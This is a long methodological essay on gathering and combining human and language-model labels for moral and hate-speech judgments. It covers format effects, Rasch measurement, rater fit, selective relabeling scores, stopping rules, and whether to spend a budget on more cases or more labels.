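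The choice of version had a modest effect on models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained a separate language classifier on each version's labels and tested each one on the labels from all five. For offensive language, the classifier trained on single-screen labels had the lowest balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets), 77.2%, while the others ranged from 79.2% to 80.2%. Unlike in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, classifiers did no better when tested on labels from the version they were trained on.

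Several of the same researchers repeated the exercise with seven language models, which now do some of this labeling. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had each model label the same 3,000 tweets in 12 designs, three times per design. The designs varied whether the model answered the two questions together or separately and in which order, whether it saw tweets singly or in groups of six, and whether it had to state its confidence. Median agreement (kappa) was 0.91 between repeated runs of the same design, but 0.76 when only the design changed. A researcher who checked the labels only by repeating one design would therefore have trusted them too much.

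Showing six tweets at once lowered the share of tweets that the models called offensive by 5.9 points, and asking the models for their confidence raised it by 2.3 points. Changing the design moved the models' estimates about twice as much as changing the form moved the human workers' estimates (a standard deviation of 5.6 to 5.7 points), but the 12 designs and the five human forms did not vary the same things.

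Reiter and colleagues also found that grouping tweets raised the share labeled hate speech for three models and lowered it for four, so no single correction for that format would work for all of them. If human raters differ in the same way, balancing formats across a large group can still cancel the average effect, but each rater's labels will keep their own bias.

### One format per rater, or several

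There are two basic ways to assign formats. Each rater can see one, as in the experiments by Kern and colleagues and by Bigman and Gray, or each can see several, as in the study by Paulo and colleagues. If the target is the population's average view, spreading the formats over different raters usually gives more for the money. The variance formula for occasion, person and format shows this for four labels on one case, with all three variances set to 1 and the formats' biases independent:

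| Four labels on one case | Error variance |
| --- | --- |
| Four raters, all in the same format | 1.5 |
| Two raters, each answering in both of two formats | 1.25 |
| Four raters, two in each of two formats | 1.0 |
| Four raters, each in a different format | 0.75 |

The gain for a single case is often smaller than this. A format effect of 3.3 percentage points has a variance of about 0.001, while a yes/no label has a variance of up to 0.25. With three raters per case, the format effect is negligible next to the differences between people. Over thousands of cases, the differences between people average out but the format effect does not, so the main reason to use several formats is to make the dataset as a whole more accurate. An effect as large as that of Bigman and Gray's third option, however, would matter for every case.

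Showing each rater several formats measures the gap between formats more precisely than giving each rater one, because differences between people cancel. If person and occasion variances are equal, it takes half as many labels for the same precision. If each participant in the study by Paulo and colleagues had seen only one wording, each wording would have had only 34 participants, and the nine-point gap between staying on course and choosing at random would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

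The risk is that raters notice the connection and make their answers fit. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) measured how strongly people do this, using pairs of morally equivalent cases. In its main experiment, 1,313 people judged five such pairs on a six-point scale and then judged them again. Those who saw the cases on separate screens both times reduced their inconsistency by 23% on average. Those who saw both cases of a pair on one screen in the second round reduced it by 38%. Others also saw their earlier answers and had to say whether these were consistent. They reduced it by 48%, though the difference from 38% could be due to chance (p = 0.069). So people became more consistent within one short session, even without a prompt.

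These were different cases in one format, but the same thing could happen with one case in two formats. Suppose everyone judging the woman in the park sees "this was wrong" first and "this was acceptable" later, and a share r of raters repeat their earlier verdict. The average of the two formats is then 60 + 10r percent. If half of the raters repeat themselves, the researcher gets 65% and loses half of the benefit of the second wording.

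Counterbalancing, which means showing each order to half of the raters, solves this for the group. The errors from the two orders are then equal and opposite, so the average is 60% whatever r is. Counterbalancing also lets the researcher check whether raters are repeating their first answers. The two wordings differ by 20 points among first answers and by 20 × (1 − 2r) points among second answers, which is zero if half of the raters repeat themselves. If the gap shrinks like this, the second answers contain little new information, and the researcher can use only the first answers, which no earlier question has influenced.

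But counterbalancing does not correct any individual's labels. If a rater saw "this was wrong" first and then stuck to her answer, that wording still shaped her verdict. This matters most for the hospital that wants to copy one doctor's judgment, since nobody else can answer the other format for her. The hospital could ask her the two formats at separate times, as with any repeated question, or show her both together and let her resolve any conflict. The experiments on equivalent cases favour showing both together if the hospital wants her considered view. But she can become consistent by adopting the biased answer as easily as the unbiased one, and people in the main experiment fully resolved only 46% of their initial inconsistencies.

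A compromise is to give every rater several formats but never the same case twice, so that raters cannot match their answers to a case across formats. With 60 cases and two formats, half of the raters judge cases 1 to 30 in format A and cases 31 to 60 in format B, and the other half do the reverse. Because everyone uses both formats, the researcher can check whether a rater condemns more acts under one wording than the other, although 30 cases per format give only a rough estimate.

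The order of the blocks also needs counterbalancing because of the fatigue that Kern and colleagues suspected. A rater who misses the switch from "wrong" to "acceptable" will give the opposite of her view on every case in the second block. A few clear cases at the start of each block would reveal this mistake.

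## Combining answers from different formats into one label

A researcher who collects judgments of a case in several formats has to combine them into one label. Suppose a rater answers three questions about every case: "How wrong was this?" from 1 (not at all) to 7, "How acceptable was this?" from 1 to 5, and "Was this wrong?" with yes or no. One simple method is to reverse the acceptability scale, rescale all three answers to run from 0 to 1, and average them. A wrongness rating of 3 becomes (3 − 1)/6 = 0.33, and an acceptability rating of 4 becomes 1 − (4 − 1)/4 = 0.25. The researcher could instead take the majority verdict across the three formats, or keep a case only if all three agree.

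| Case | How wrong (1–7) | How acceptable (1–5) | Wrong? | Average | Vote of the formats | All must agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping a lost wallet | 6 | 2 | Yes | 0.86, wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Refusing to donate | 3 | 4 | Yes | 0.53, wrong | Not wrong | No label |
| Reading a partner's messages | 5 | 2 | No | 0.47, not wrong | Wrong | No label |

The rules give different labels for two of the three cases. The yes/no question has the most influence on the average because its answers are always 0 or 1, while people rarely use the ends of a graded scale. Dividing each format's scores by their standard deviation across cases would reduce this problem but would not fix the cut-off. A 3 on a scale that starts at "not at all wrong" means somewhat wrong, yet it counts as "not wrong" because it lies below the middle.

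Keeping only the cases where all formats agree is safer, but it discards most of the hard ones. Suppose three formats each give the target verdict with probability 0.95 on clear cases and 0.6 on hard ones, independently. All three then agree on 86% of the clear cases and 28% of the hard ones, so the share of hard cases in a dataset would fall from a half to about a quarter. Of the hard cases that remain, 23% have the wrong label.

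*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), a study of 14 models, applies a rule of this kind to its test items. Annotators pick the better of two options and rate how far moral and non-moral standards, such as etiquette, apply. A moral item passes only if at least two-thirds of them pick the intended option, at least two-thirds rate the moral standard above all others, the median moral rating is at least 2, and fewer than half find the item unclear. This suits a test that needs undisputed examples, but it would remove most of the cases needed to study moral disagreement.

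### Placing cases, questions and raters on one scale

A measurement model can use every answer without assuming that a "yes" means the same thing from every rater or to every question. The simplest one is the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for tests. As *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) explains, it makes the chance of a correct answer depend on the difference between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. In the late 1980s, John Linacre added a term for the judge who marks the answer. In a moral dataset the case takes the place of the person who sits the test, and the model for a yes/no question is

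log [P(yes) / P(no)] = θ − δ − α

Here θ is the case's position on a scale of wrongness, δ is the question's difficulty, and α is the rater's severity. Difficulty is higher for "Was this seriously wrong?" than for "Was this wrong?" because fewer acts get a "yes". The term "severity" comes from exams, where a severe marker gives low marks. On a scale of wrongness, low marks mean "not wrong", so a rater with a high α is less likely to call an act wrong.

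Suppose δ is 0 for "wrong" and 2 for "seriously wrong". Dana condemns easily (α = −1) and Eli rarely does (α = 1). Both say that the woman in the park did something wrong, but not something seriously wrong. The best estimate of θ is the value at which the model predicts as many "yes" answers as the raters gave, in this case two out of four. At θ = 1, the four chances of a "yes" are 88% and 50% for Dana and 50% and 12% for Eli, which add up to two. If different pairs of raters had given exactly the same answers, the estimates would be as follows:

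| Raters who gave these answers | Estimated θ | Chance that a rater with α = 0 calls the act wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two like Dana | 0 | 50% |
| Dana and Eli | 1 | 73% |
| Two like Eli | 2 | 88% |

A simple average would give all three the same label. But the adjustment is small compared with the uncertainty, since the standard error of θ is about 1.2 with only four answers. Like a second wording, the adjustment therefore mainly helps the dataset as a whole.

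For graded answers, the model describes each step up the scale:

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The new term, τ_k, is how hard it is to choose answer k instead of the answer just below it. For example, a question with δ = 0 might offer the options "not wrong", "somewhat wrong" and "very wrong", with τ₁ = −1 and τ₂ = 1. If the case is at θ = 1 and the rater has α = 0, the log-odds of the two steps are 2 and 0, so the three answers have relative weights 1, e² and e². The rater answers "not wrong" 6% of the time and each of the others 47% of the time. Eli's step log-odds are 1 and −1, which give 21%, 58% and 21%. The researcher can estimate the steps separately for each question, so a 4 on one scale need not correspond to a 4 on another, but she still has to reverse the acceptability scale.

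### Why raters and cases must overlap

If Dana judges only cases 1 to 30 and Eli judges only cases 31 to 60, the model cannot separate how harsh each rater is from how bad the acts are. Adding 1 to Dana's α and to the θ of all her cases leaves every predicted answer unchanged. Some raters therefore have to judge the same cases, and these overlaps must connect all the raters, at least indirectly. Likewise, if one question is used only for some cases, other questions have to link those cases to the rest.

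A researcher who pooled published moral psychology studies would have trouble meeting this requirement. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, points out that researchers almost always ask whether actions in moral dilemmas are permissible, whether impure acts are wrong, and how much blame people deserve for harm. If impure acts got higher ratings, the researcher could not tell from the model whether people condemn those acts more or say "yes" more readily when asked if something is wrong.

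### A scale for hate speech

The fullest application of this model to contested judgments is the hate speech scale in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020). In the study, 11,143 workers in the United States labeled about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They answered ten questions about each comment rather than one. Nine covered its sentiment, whether it was disrespectful, insulting, humiliating or dehumanizing, whether it attacked a group or called it inferior, and whether it called for violence or genocide. The tenth was a yes/no question about whether it was hate speech.

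Each worker judged 26 comments, of which 20 were new and six came from a small reference set covering the whole range from supportive to genocidal. About four workers judged each new comment, while 500 to 1,200 judged each reference comment. The overlap linked all the workers in one network, with no two points more than six steps apart. The model could then estimate each worker's severity by comparing her answers with those of others on the same comments. Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for these severities, where 1 would mean no estimation error.

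The questions ranked in difficulty roughly as the researchers had predicted. Negative sentiment was the easiest to assign (δ = −2.62), dehumanization was in the middle (0.61), and a call for genocide was the hardest (3.11). The average score of the reference comments also rose from each planned level to the next, but hostile comments scored about the same as dehumanizing ones, and violent comments about the same as genocidal ones.

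The scale also contained information that the yes/no hate-speech question missed, since workers' agreement on that question had a correlation of only 0.60 with a comment's score. But more answer options did not always provide more information. Kennedy and colleagues merged options because workers did not use them consistently, and *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) reports that the genocide question ended up with two options instead of five.

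No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to fit such a model to people's verdicts on moral cases. In the nearest recent work, Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the same ten questions about 5,990 of the comments. A scale built only from the models' answers ranked comments almost as the human scale did (rank correlation 0.92), but the models reported dehumanization, violence or genocide only for more extreme comments than people did. On those three questions the steps between answers were also out of order, so some answer options were not the most likely choice for any comment. The models still agreed fairly closely on the violence question (Krippendorff's alpha 0.76), so a researcher who checked only agreement would have missed the problem.

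### Raters who do not fit

Under this model, two careful raters can disagree often because one is more severe, so the test of a rater is whether her answers are predictable given her own severity. Kennedy and colleagues measured this with the infit mean-square, which is the sum of the squared gaps between a rater's answers and the model's predictions, divided by the sum that chance would produce if the model were correct. A value of 1 is as expected, higher values mean more noise, and lower values mean answers that are too regular.

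They excluded workers whose infit was above 1.9 or below 0.37, along with those who rarely reported that a comment was about an identity group. These two checks removed 24% of the workers and left 8,472. Further filters, such as speed and location, reduced the number to 7,619. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) gives 8,472 raters and 39,565 comments for the cleaned corpus.

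A short calculation suggests that on yes/no moral cases, as with repeated items, these cut-offs would catch random clickers mainly when the cases are clear. When the model gives one verdict a probability of 90%, someone who clicks at random has an expected infit of 4.6 and is easy to spot. When the model gives it 60%, their expected infit is 1.08, which is hard to distinguish from other annotators'.

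But unlike repeated items, infit also penalizes raters for unusual views. Suppose a rater takes the opposite of the usual view on one clear case in eight, perhaps because she condemns eating meat, and otherwise answers as the model predicts. Her expected infit is about 1.9, because one severity number cannot describe someone who is strict about animals and lenient about everything else. A rater who always gives the more likely verdict on clear cases has an infit of 0.11, so the lower cut-off excludes her for being consistent.

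A related limitation, according to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), is that standard versions of the model assume raters are equally consistent across questions and across the things they judge, which was not true of the kidney raters. Generalized versions relax most of these assumptions, but the common ones assume that positions on the scale follow a bell curve, whereas in a dataset that mixes obvious wrongs with harmless acts they form two clumps. Researchers in the Rasch tradition prefer to keep the simple model and treat poor fit as a sign of a problem with a question or a rater.

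### Wrong, blameworthy and "would you do it?"

The model puts every question on a single scale. That works if "wrong" and "seriously wrong" differ only in degree, but it fails if two questions depend on different facts about the case.

Suppose two men each throw a stone at a neighbour, intending to hurt him, and one misses. Raters might give both throws a 6 for wrongness but give the man who missed a 4 for blame and the other man a 6. Averaging the two ratings gives 5 for the man who missed and 6 for the other. A model trained on these averages would learn that missing made the throw one point less bad, although the difference was zero for wrongness and two for blame.

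*Moral judgment as information processing* summarizes Fiery Cushman's 2008 proposal that judgments of wrongness depend on what the agent believed and wanted, while judgments of blame also depend on what the agent caused. He grouped permissibility with wrongness and punishment with blame. *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments* notes that the interaction between intent and causation in Cushman's data was weak, and that he did not use a statistical model that would show whether it generalizes to other people and stories. But the broad distinction has lasted, and a 2026 review by Kupfer and colleagues, *Mental states: When they matter to moral judgments and when they don't*, also concludes that mental states and outcomes carry different weights in judgments of wrongness, blame, punishment, praise and character.

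The evidence that wrongness and permissibility differ is less clear. Malle describes an experiment with the trolley dilemma, in which switching a train to another track kills one person and saves five. In one group, 65% said switching was permissible. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of a second group should have called the switch morally wrong, but 49% did. The wording may not explain the whole gap, because only the second group learned what the agent had decided.

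Other studies found almost no difference, including the experiment by O'Hara and colleagues. Malle reports that Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal found no difference in average ratings among "wrong", "blame", "impermissible", "unacceptable" and "should". He suspects that the designs hid a difference, because raters judged acts that had already happened and used rating scales throughout, which may have led them to read "permissible" as another way of asking about wrongness. He has no direct evidence for this, but it is a reason for caution, because raters who treat two questions as the same will give matching answers without making two separate judgments.

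The question "Would you do it?" is the clearest case for keeping answers separate. Malle classes it as a question about a decision and cites studies in which it produced different patterns of answers from questions about what is right. A person can think that switching the train is permissible and know that she could not bring herself to do it. Averaging her two answers gives a middling score that is wrong for both.

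### Checking whether formats can share a label

The ten hate-speech questions all correlated positively with each other, from 0.31 to 0.93. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because careless answers can lower the correlation between two questions that measure the same thing. It is better to compare pairs of raters. Suppose that, across cases, two raters' answers correlate at 0.45 when they answer the same question and at 0.36 when they answer different questions. If the questions measured the same thing and were equally noisy, the two correlations would be equal. Their ratio, 0.8, estimates how strongly the two questions would correlate if each had unlimited raters.

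A high correlation can hide a difference like the one between the stone throwers. Suppose wrongness has a standard deviation of 2 points across cases, and blame equals wrongness except in failed attempts, where it is 2 points lower. If a tenth of the cases are failed attempts, the correlation between wrongness and blame is 0.96. An overall measure of fit could miss the difference for the same reason. The researcher should therefore compare the questions within each theoretically important kind of case, such as attempts, accidents and completed harms. Psychometricians call this a test for *differential item functioning*, and Kennedy and colleagues recommend it to check whether a question works differently for some groups of comments.

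The same comparison of rater pairs shows how much a second format is worth. A format can shift the answers to every case by the same amount, and the measurement model removes this shift by estimating δ. But a format can also affect some cases more than others, and δ cannot capture that. If L different raters give one answer each, spread evenly over F formats, the error variance that remains in a case's average is

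σ²(case × format)/F + σ²(rest)/L

"Rest" includes differences between people and between occasions. Only adding formats shrinks the first term. In the example, if each answer has a variance of 1, the first variance is 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09 and the second is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

| Labels per case | One format | Two formats | Three formats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.182 | 0.137 | 0.122 |
| 30 | 0.108 | 0.063 | 0.048 |
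| Unlimited | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.030 |

Splitting fourteen labels between two formats gives an error variance of 0.084, which is lower than any number of labels in one format can achieve. This assumes that the formats are interchangeable ways of asking the same question.

### Keeping the answers separate

A researcher who doubts that two formats measure the same thing can store the answers separately and train a model with one output per question. If she later wants a combined score, calculating it from these outputs may be only slightly less accurate than predicting it directly. Kennedy and colleagues trained one version of a language model to predict the hate-speech score directly and others to predict the ten answers, then calculated the score from those predictions. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.84 either way, and the typical (root mean square) error was 1.08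 for the direct version and about 1.12 for the others.

Keeping a separate output for each question leaves fewer labels for each one. With three questions, six labels on a case become two per question, so the researcher should merge formats where she can. "Wrong" and a reversed "acceptable" are reasonable candidates for merging if they pass the checks, but blame and "would you do it?" should stay separate.

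## Choosing which cases to label again

Merging formats gives a researcher more labels per case, but collecting the same number for every case wastes many of them. Suppose 1,000 cases each have a right verdict, and each rater gives it 80% of the time. After three labels per case, about 520 cases have three identical answers. Two more labels can't overturn those majorities, because the closest possible vote is 3–2. Collecting two more labels for every case takes 2,000 labels, about 1,040 of which can't change the majority, and leaves about 58 wrong verdicts. Collecting four more labels for only the 480 or so split cases takes about 1,920 labels and leaves about 36 wrong verdicts.

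This waste also occurs in commercial labeling. *Minority Reports* (2025) examined two image datasets that a professional platform had labeled again, and found that a policy of skipping redundant labels could cut costs by 35% while preserving more than 99.9% of the majority verdicts. The second figure measures agreement with the full set of votes, not how many verdicts were right.

### Scoring the uncertainty

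Ipeirotis and colleagues tested selective rules that work as follows:

1. Collect three labels for every case.
2. Give each case a score for how uncertain its verdict is.
3. Buy two more labels for the case with the highest score. (Two at a time keeps the total odd.)
4. Update that case's score and go back to step 3 until the money runs out.

Choosing cases by entropy can waste labels on cases that are already settled. Entropy measures how mixed the answers are, from 0 (all the same) to 1 (evenly split), but ignores how many answers there are. If each rater is right 60% of the time, a case with 1,000 labels will have about 600 right and 400 wrong ones. The majority verdict is practically certain, yet the entropy is about the same as that of a 3–2 split, so the researcher keeps buying labels for the case.

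Three identical answers have an entropy of zero, so a researcher who chooses cases by entropy never returns to those cases. If raters are right 60% of the time, 6.4% of all cases start with three identical wrong answers, and those verdicts stay wrong however much she spends. A standard correction for small samples does not solve the problem. In simulations by Ipeirotis and colleagues, the entropy rule chose useful cases at first, but relabeling all cases equally worked better as the number of labels grew.

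Their alternative takes the number of answers into account. Suppose the researcher starts with no idea what share of raters would call the act wrong, so that every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After a answers of "wrong" and b answers of "not wrong", her estimate of that share follows a Beta distribution with parameters a + 1 and b + 1. The score is the probability that the share lies on the other side of 50% from the current majority:

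S = min(I, 1 − I), where I = I₀.₅(a + 1, b + 1)

Here I is the probability that the share is below one half. If a is the larger count and b the smaller, S is the chance that a + b + 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at least a + 1 heads, which is easy to calculate by hand. For three identical answers, that means four heads in four tosses, or 1/16. For three against two, it means at least four heads in six tosses, or 22/64.

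| Answers | Entropy | Beta score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3–0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2–1 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 3–2 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| 4–1 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 6–1 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 600–400 | 0.97 | almost 0 |
| 500–500 | 1 | 0.50 |

The researcher now leaves the 600–400 case alone. She also returns to the 3–0 cases eventually, because a split case scores lower than they do once it reaches 6–1.

Ipeirotis and colleagues compared this rule with equal relabeling on their eight datasets, with raters who were right 60% of the time. They scored the resulting models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Averaged over the whole labeling run, AUC was 0.789 with the Beta score and 0.770 with equal relabeling. The Beta score did better on every dataset, though on two by only 0.002 or 0.003. The runs went up to about 4,000 labels for what appear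 to be 100 cases, far more per case than a moral dataset usually has.

The Beta score treats both verdicts as equally likely beforehand, which may not suit a dataset of mostly harmless acts. A second version estimates from the data how common each verdict is. If only a tenth of the acts are wrong, three answers of "wrong" score 0.31, while three answers of "not wrong" score less than 0.01. The second version produced more accurate labels on the two most unbalanced datasets, but the average AUC of the models was again 0.789.

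### Using a model's own doubts

Both versions judge each case only by its own answers. But suppose three careless raters excuse a man who kept a lost wallet, while the dataset contains twenty other cases of people keeping found property, all labeled "wrong". Those cases suggest that the wallet verdict is a mistake, and a model trained on the whole dataset can detect this.

Ipeirotis and colleagues trained a random forest of ten decision trees on the current labels and averaged the trees' probabilities that a case was positive. Their model score is 0.5 minus the distance between that average and 0.5, so it is highest when the prediction is most uncertain. Used alone, this score reached an average AUC of 0.809, but it was less dependable than the Beta score and did worse than equal relabeling on one dataset. The square root of the two scores' product reached 0.823 and beat equal relabeling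 on every dataset.

Because the score multiplies label uncertainty by model uncertainty, a case scores low if either one is low. A case with three identical answers and a model probability of 50% scores √(0.0625 × 0.5) = 0.18. A case with a 3–2 split and a model probability of 95% scores √(0.344 × 0.05) = 0.13, so the unanimous case now comes first.

A model trained on faulty labels seems to be good at finding the faults because a wrong label makes nearby cases harder to model, which raises the model's uncertainty there. Ipeirotis and colleagues call this "self-healing". They also tested another explanation, that the model picks out cases near the boundary between the two verdicts, where extra information is most useful. For this they tried two other versions of the method. One scored each case with a model that had not trained on it, as active learning (choosing which cases to label with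 a model's help) usually does. The other used a model trained on perfect labels. Both were much less effective, and the model trained on perfect labels kept selecting the same few cases.

A model's uncertainty is a limited guide to which moral cases need new labels. If a misleading wording affects a whole family of similar cases in the same way, their labels are consistent with each other, so they give the model no reason to be uncertain. The model may also be uncertain about an unusual case that was labeled correctly. For example, a model that has learned that lying is wrong may be uncertain about lying to a burglar, and the researcher would then pay for new labels that weren't needed.

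These simulations used artificial raters, but there is some support from real ones. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) reports that selection methods designed for noisy annotators, including *ActiveLab* (2023), did better than methods that only look for informative cases. *ActiveLab* scores labeled and unlabeled cases together and can choose either kind to label next. The comparison included AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, where an article usually has a right answer.

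### Cases that stay divided

If a population is evenly split on a case, its Beta score doesn't converge as labels accumulate. After a thousand labels, the score is as likely to be above 0.25 as it was after a few dozen. A slight majority also requires many labels. The kidney pair that split raters 53 to 47, for example, would typically need about 750 labels to bring its score below 0.05.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 moral cases are clear, with 95% of raters giving the same answer, and raters are evenly divided on the other 100. A researcher collects three labels per case and then has 2,000 more to assign. About 130 of the clear cases have a split vote, and most need only two more labels before their scores fall to that of a 4–1 split. By a rough calculation, about four-fifths of the extra labels go to the 100 divided cases, where they only confirm that people disagree.

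Real moral labels show a similar pattern. In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) used a corpus of 35,000 tweets that 23 annotators had marked for moral elements such as care and betrayal, with about four annotators per tweet. They simulated collecting these labels in rounds, each time choosing the tweets on which a model was least certain. Early in training, the model got worse at matching individual annotators. Van der Meer and colleagues attribute this to the rule, which tended to select tweets that already had labels and on which annotators disagreed irreconcilably.

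Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that high entropy can be part of the task and need not signal a lack of information. They describe an alternative by Baumler and colleagues, who train a model to predict how much annotators will disagree on each case, then choose the cases where the predicted disagreement differs most from the main model's uncertainty. If people and the main model are both evenly divided on a case, it doesn't need to be labeled again. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) addresses this prediction problem for arguments that involve values.

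### When to stop

Accepting a verdict as soon as its score falls below a threshold, such as 0.05, is risky on divided cases. The researcher checks the score after each new set of labels, and each check is another chance to mistake chance for agreement. If raters are evenly split and she checks after every two labels up to a total of 21, the score will fall below 0.05 at some point in about 26% of such cases, and she will wrongly record a confident verdict for them.

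The simplest safeguard is to cap the number of labels per case. With a limit of 11, the 100 divided cases in the example can receive at most 800 of the 2,000 extra labels. If the goal is a verdict with an assumed right answer, the researcher can mark cases that reach the cap as unresolved instead of recording the narrow majority's verdict as correct.

If the target is the spread of views, she should stop when she knows the share of each answer precisely enough. The same Beta distribution gives the uncertainty of the share after K = a + b answers:

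standard deviation = √[(a + 1)(b + 1) / ((K + 2)²(K + 3))]

Suppose a researcher estimates the probability of a "yes" answer to a moral question, starting from a uniform prior, and wants the posterior standard deviation to be at most 10 percentage points. She can stop after 7 identical answers, after 15 answers that split 12–3, or after 22 that split evenly. Evenly divided cases need only about three times as many answers as unanimous ones, and she ends up with a usable soft label. A limit of 5 points would take nearly 100 answers on an evenly divided case.

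She may also want positive evidence that raters are divided on a case. To be about 90% sure that the share choosing one answer lies between 40 and 60%, she needs around 70 labels, even if the split is exactly even. She can afford that for only a few important cases. She may do better to spend some of that money on asking the same raters again, to distinguish firm disagreement from indecision.

Any selective rule can distort soft labels. Suppose 70% of a population would call an act wrong, and a researcher stops after three identical answers but otherwise collects two more. Over many such cases, the recorded share of "wrong" answers averages 73%, because she stops early when the first answers happen to agree. The first three answers alone average 70%, so she should use only those for totals over many cases.

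Choosing who answers next can distort the proportions too. Van der Meer and colleagues tested ways of selecting annotators to bring in minority views, using conversations with about 73 safety judgments each. Choosing annotators at random eventually produced about the same variety of labels as the full set for 64% of conversations. Choosing whichever annotators differed most from the others did so for only 17%, because it made many conversations look more disputed than they were.

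*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) adds a component to a text classifier that learns each annotator's moral perspective, and it concludes that disagreement is a learnable feature instead of noise. If a model can predict who will condemn an act from how they judged other acts, a researcher learns more by having the same raters judge varied cases than by collecting more labels for one case that divides them. The method is weaker at producing a single verdict, and it requires knowing whose judgment is being predicted.

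### Choosing questions for one person

The hospital that wants to copy one doctor's judgment can also choose to ask her about the pairs of patients on which a model of her priorities is least certain. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons, and compared two selection methods with random questions.

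When simulated people had fixed priorities and wavered mainly on close calls, the Bayesian method, the better of the two, still beat choosing questions at random. When their priorities varied from question to question, neither method beat random choice in most settings. The kidney data could not separate these two explanations of why raters contradict themselves, so it is unclear whether selecting questions would help with real people. After a lasting change of mind, the Bayesian method recovered within about 20 questions when there were five patient features, but with ten, both methods often only matched random choice or did worse.

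*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that asking the same expert again can reduce errors much as asking several annotators would. Its theoretical model treats errors as rare and independent, which fits moral answers poorly because the doctor's inconsistencies will cluster on close calls. A cap of perhaps five answers per pair would stop the hospital from asking her endlessly about patients she considers equal.

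### Relabeling the answers that look wrong

In many projects, someone reads through the labels without using a score and sends back the ones that look mistaken. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) describes automated methods that separate clean labeled cases from suspect ones and send the most informative suspect cases back for another label.

Relabeling only the cases whose labels look wrong is reasonable for photographs of cats, but on moral cases it can bias the data toward the opinions of the dataset's makers. Suppose raters are evenly split on 100 cases that the makers all consider "not wrong". With one label each, about 50 cases are labeled "wrong". The makers take these labels for errors and replace each with a new rater's answer, and about 25 of the new answers are "not wrong". Now 75 cases are labeled "not wrong", and another round would raise that to about 87. Every rater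 answered honestly, and the published labels would not reveal the procedure. If the makers instead keep the original answers, add two more to each disputed case and take the majority, 62 or 63 cases are labeled "not wrong", which is better but still biased.

The ordinary Beta score avoids this bias because it gives a 3–2 split the same score whichever verdict is ahead. The version that adjusts for how common each verdict is has the bias because, when wrong acts are rare, it sends unanimous "wrong" verdicts back for relabeling far more often than unanimous "not wrong" ones. Dataset makers who review suspicious labels by hand can also relabel a random sample of the rest. If verdicts change at similar rates in both groups, the makers were flagging labels they disagreed with rather than mistakes.

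## Dividing a training budget between more cases and more labels

A researcher who asks which cases to relabel has already decided to buy labels, but the same money could buy new cases. Sheng and colleagues reduced this choice to two prices. If a case costs c_case to obtain and each label costs c_label, a dataset of N cases with K labels each costs

total cost = N × (c_case + K × c_label)

Adding a label to an existing case costs c_label, while adding a new case with one label costs c_case + c_label. The *cost ratio* ρ is c_case divided by c_label, so a dataset of N cases with K labels each costs as much as N × (ρ + K) labels. At a cost ratio of 3, a budget worth 8,000 labels pays for either 2,000 cases with one label each or 1,000 cases with five.

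The cost ratio ρ depends heavily on where the cases come from. A computer can generate new pairs of kidney patients for almost nothing, so ρ is close to zero. But a person has to write and check a story about a charity collector, which may take longer than judging it.

### The cost of one reliable label

Suppose a researcher wants each verdict to be right at least 90% of the time. By the formula for majority votes, this takes about 40 labels per case if each label is right 60% of the time, nine at 70%, five at 80% and one at 90%.

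Raising p from 0.7 to 0.8 therefore saves four labels per case, or 4,000 labels on a dataset of 1,000 cases. If a pilot study of 1,000 labels finds a wording that raises p this much, it saves as many labels as it used after 250 cases. Better raters also raise p. If cases are free, it is worth paying up to 1.8 times as much per label for a rater who is right 80% of the time as for one who is right 70% of the time.

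The saving is proportionally smaller when cases are expensive. At a cost ratio of 10, one reliable verdict costs 19 units at p = 0.7 and 15 at p = 0.8, a saving of 21% instead of 44%. A clearer question also reduces only the disagreement that comes from confusion. If 45% of people hold the other view after careful thought, no wording will raise p much above 0.55.

Training labels don't each need to be reliable, because errors on similar cases partly cancel. A model may therefore learn more from 1,000 doubtful labels on different cases than from 111 reliable ones.

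### When relabeling beat new cases

Ipeirotis and colleagues tested this with the simulated raters and decision trees described earlier. They started with a fixed set of mushrooms, labeled edible or poisonous, and compared using the next label on the mushroom with the fewest labels with using it on a new mushroom. In this first comparison, new mushrooms were free to acquire.

Relabeling produced the better model with p = 0.6 and 100 mushrooms to start with, but adding new mushrooms worked better with p = 0.8 and 50 mushrooms. By the end of the second experiment, relabeling had given each of the 50 mushrooms about 100 labels. Their labels were practically perfect, so further relabeling was useless and the model needed training examples of more kinds of mushroom.

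A learning curve, which plots a model's accuracy against the number of training cases, explains both results. The curve typically rises steeply and then flattens, and more accurate labels raise the whole curve. Adding a case moves the researcher right along her current curve, while relabeling moves her to a higher one. The better use of her budget is whichever adds more accuracy per unit of cost. At p = 0.8 with 50 cases, the curve was still steep, so adding cases was worthwhile. At p = 0.6 with 100 cases, it was flatter and far below the curve for perfect labels, so relabeling had a lot of room to improve accuracy.

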